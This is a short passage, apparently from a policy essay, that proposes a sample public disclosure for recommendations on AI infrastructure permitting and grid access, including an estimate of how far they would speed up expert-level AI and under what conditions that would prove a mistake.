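- any redesign they rejected, and why

The core of the disclosure for the two recommendations could be short: "We expect these measures to bring expert-level AI forward by about two days, and by about three weeks at most. The estimate depends mainly on how many projects have chips and money but lack permits or grid connections. We think the added power and wider use of AI justify this acceleration. We will have been wrong if automated research proves dangerous and safety researchers needed the lost time."
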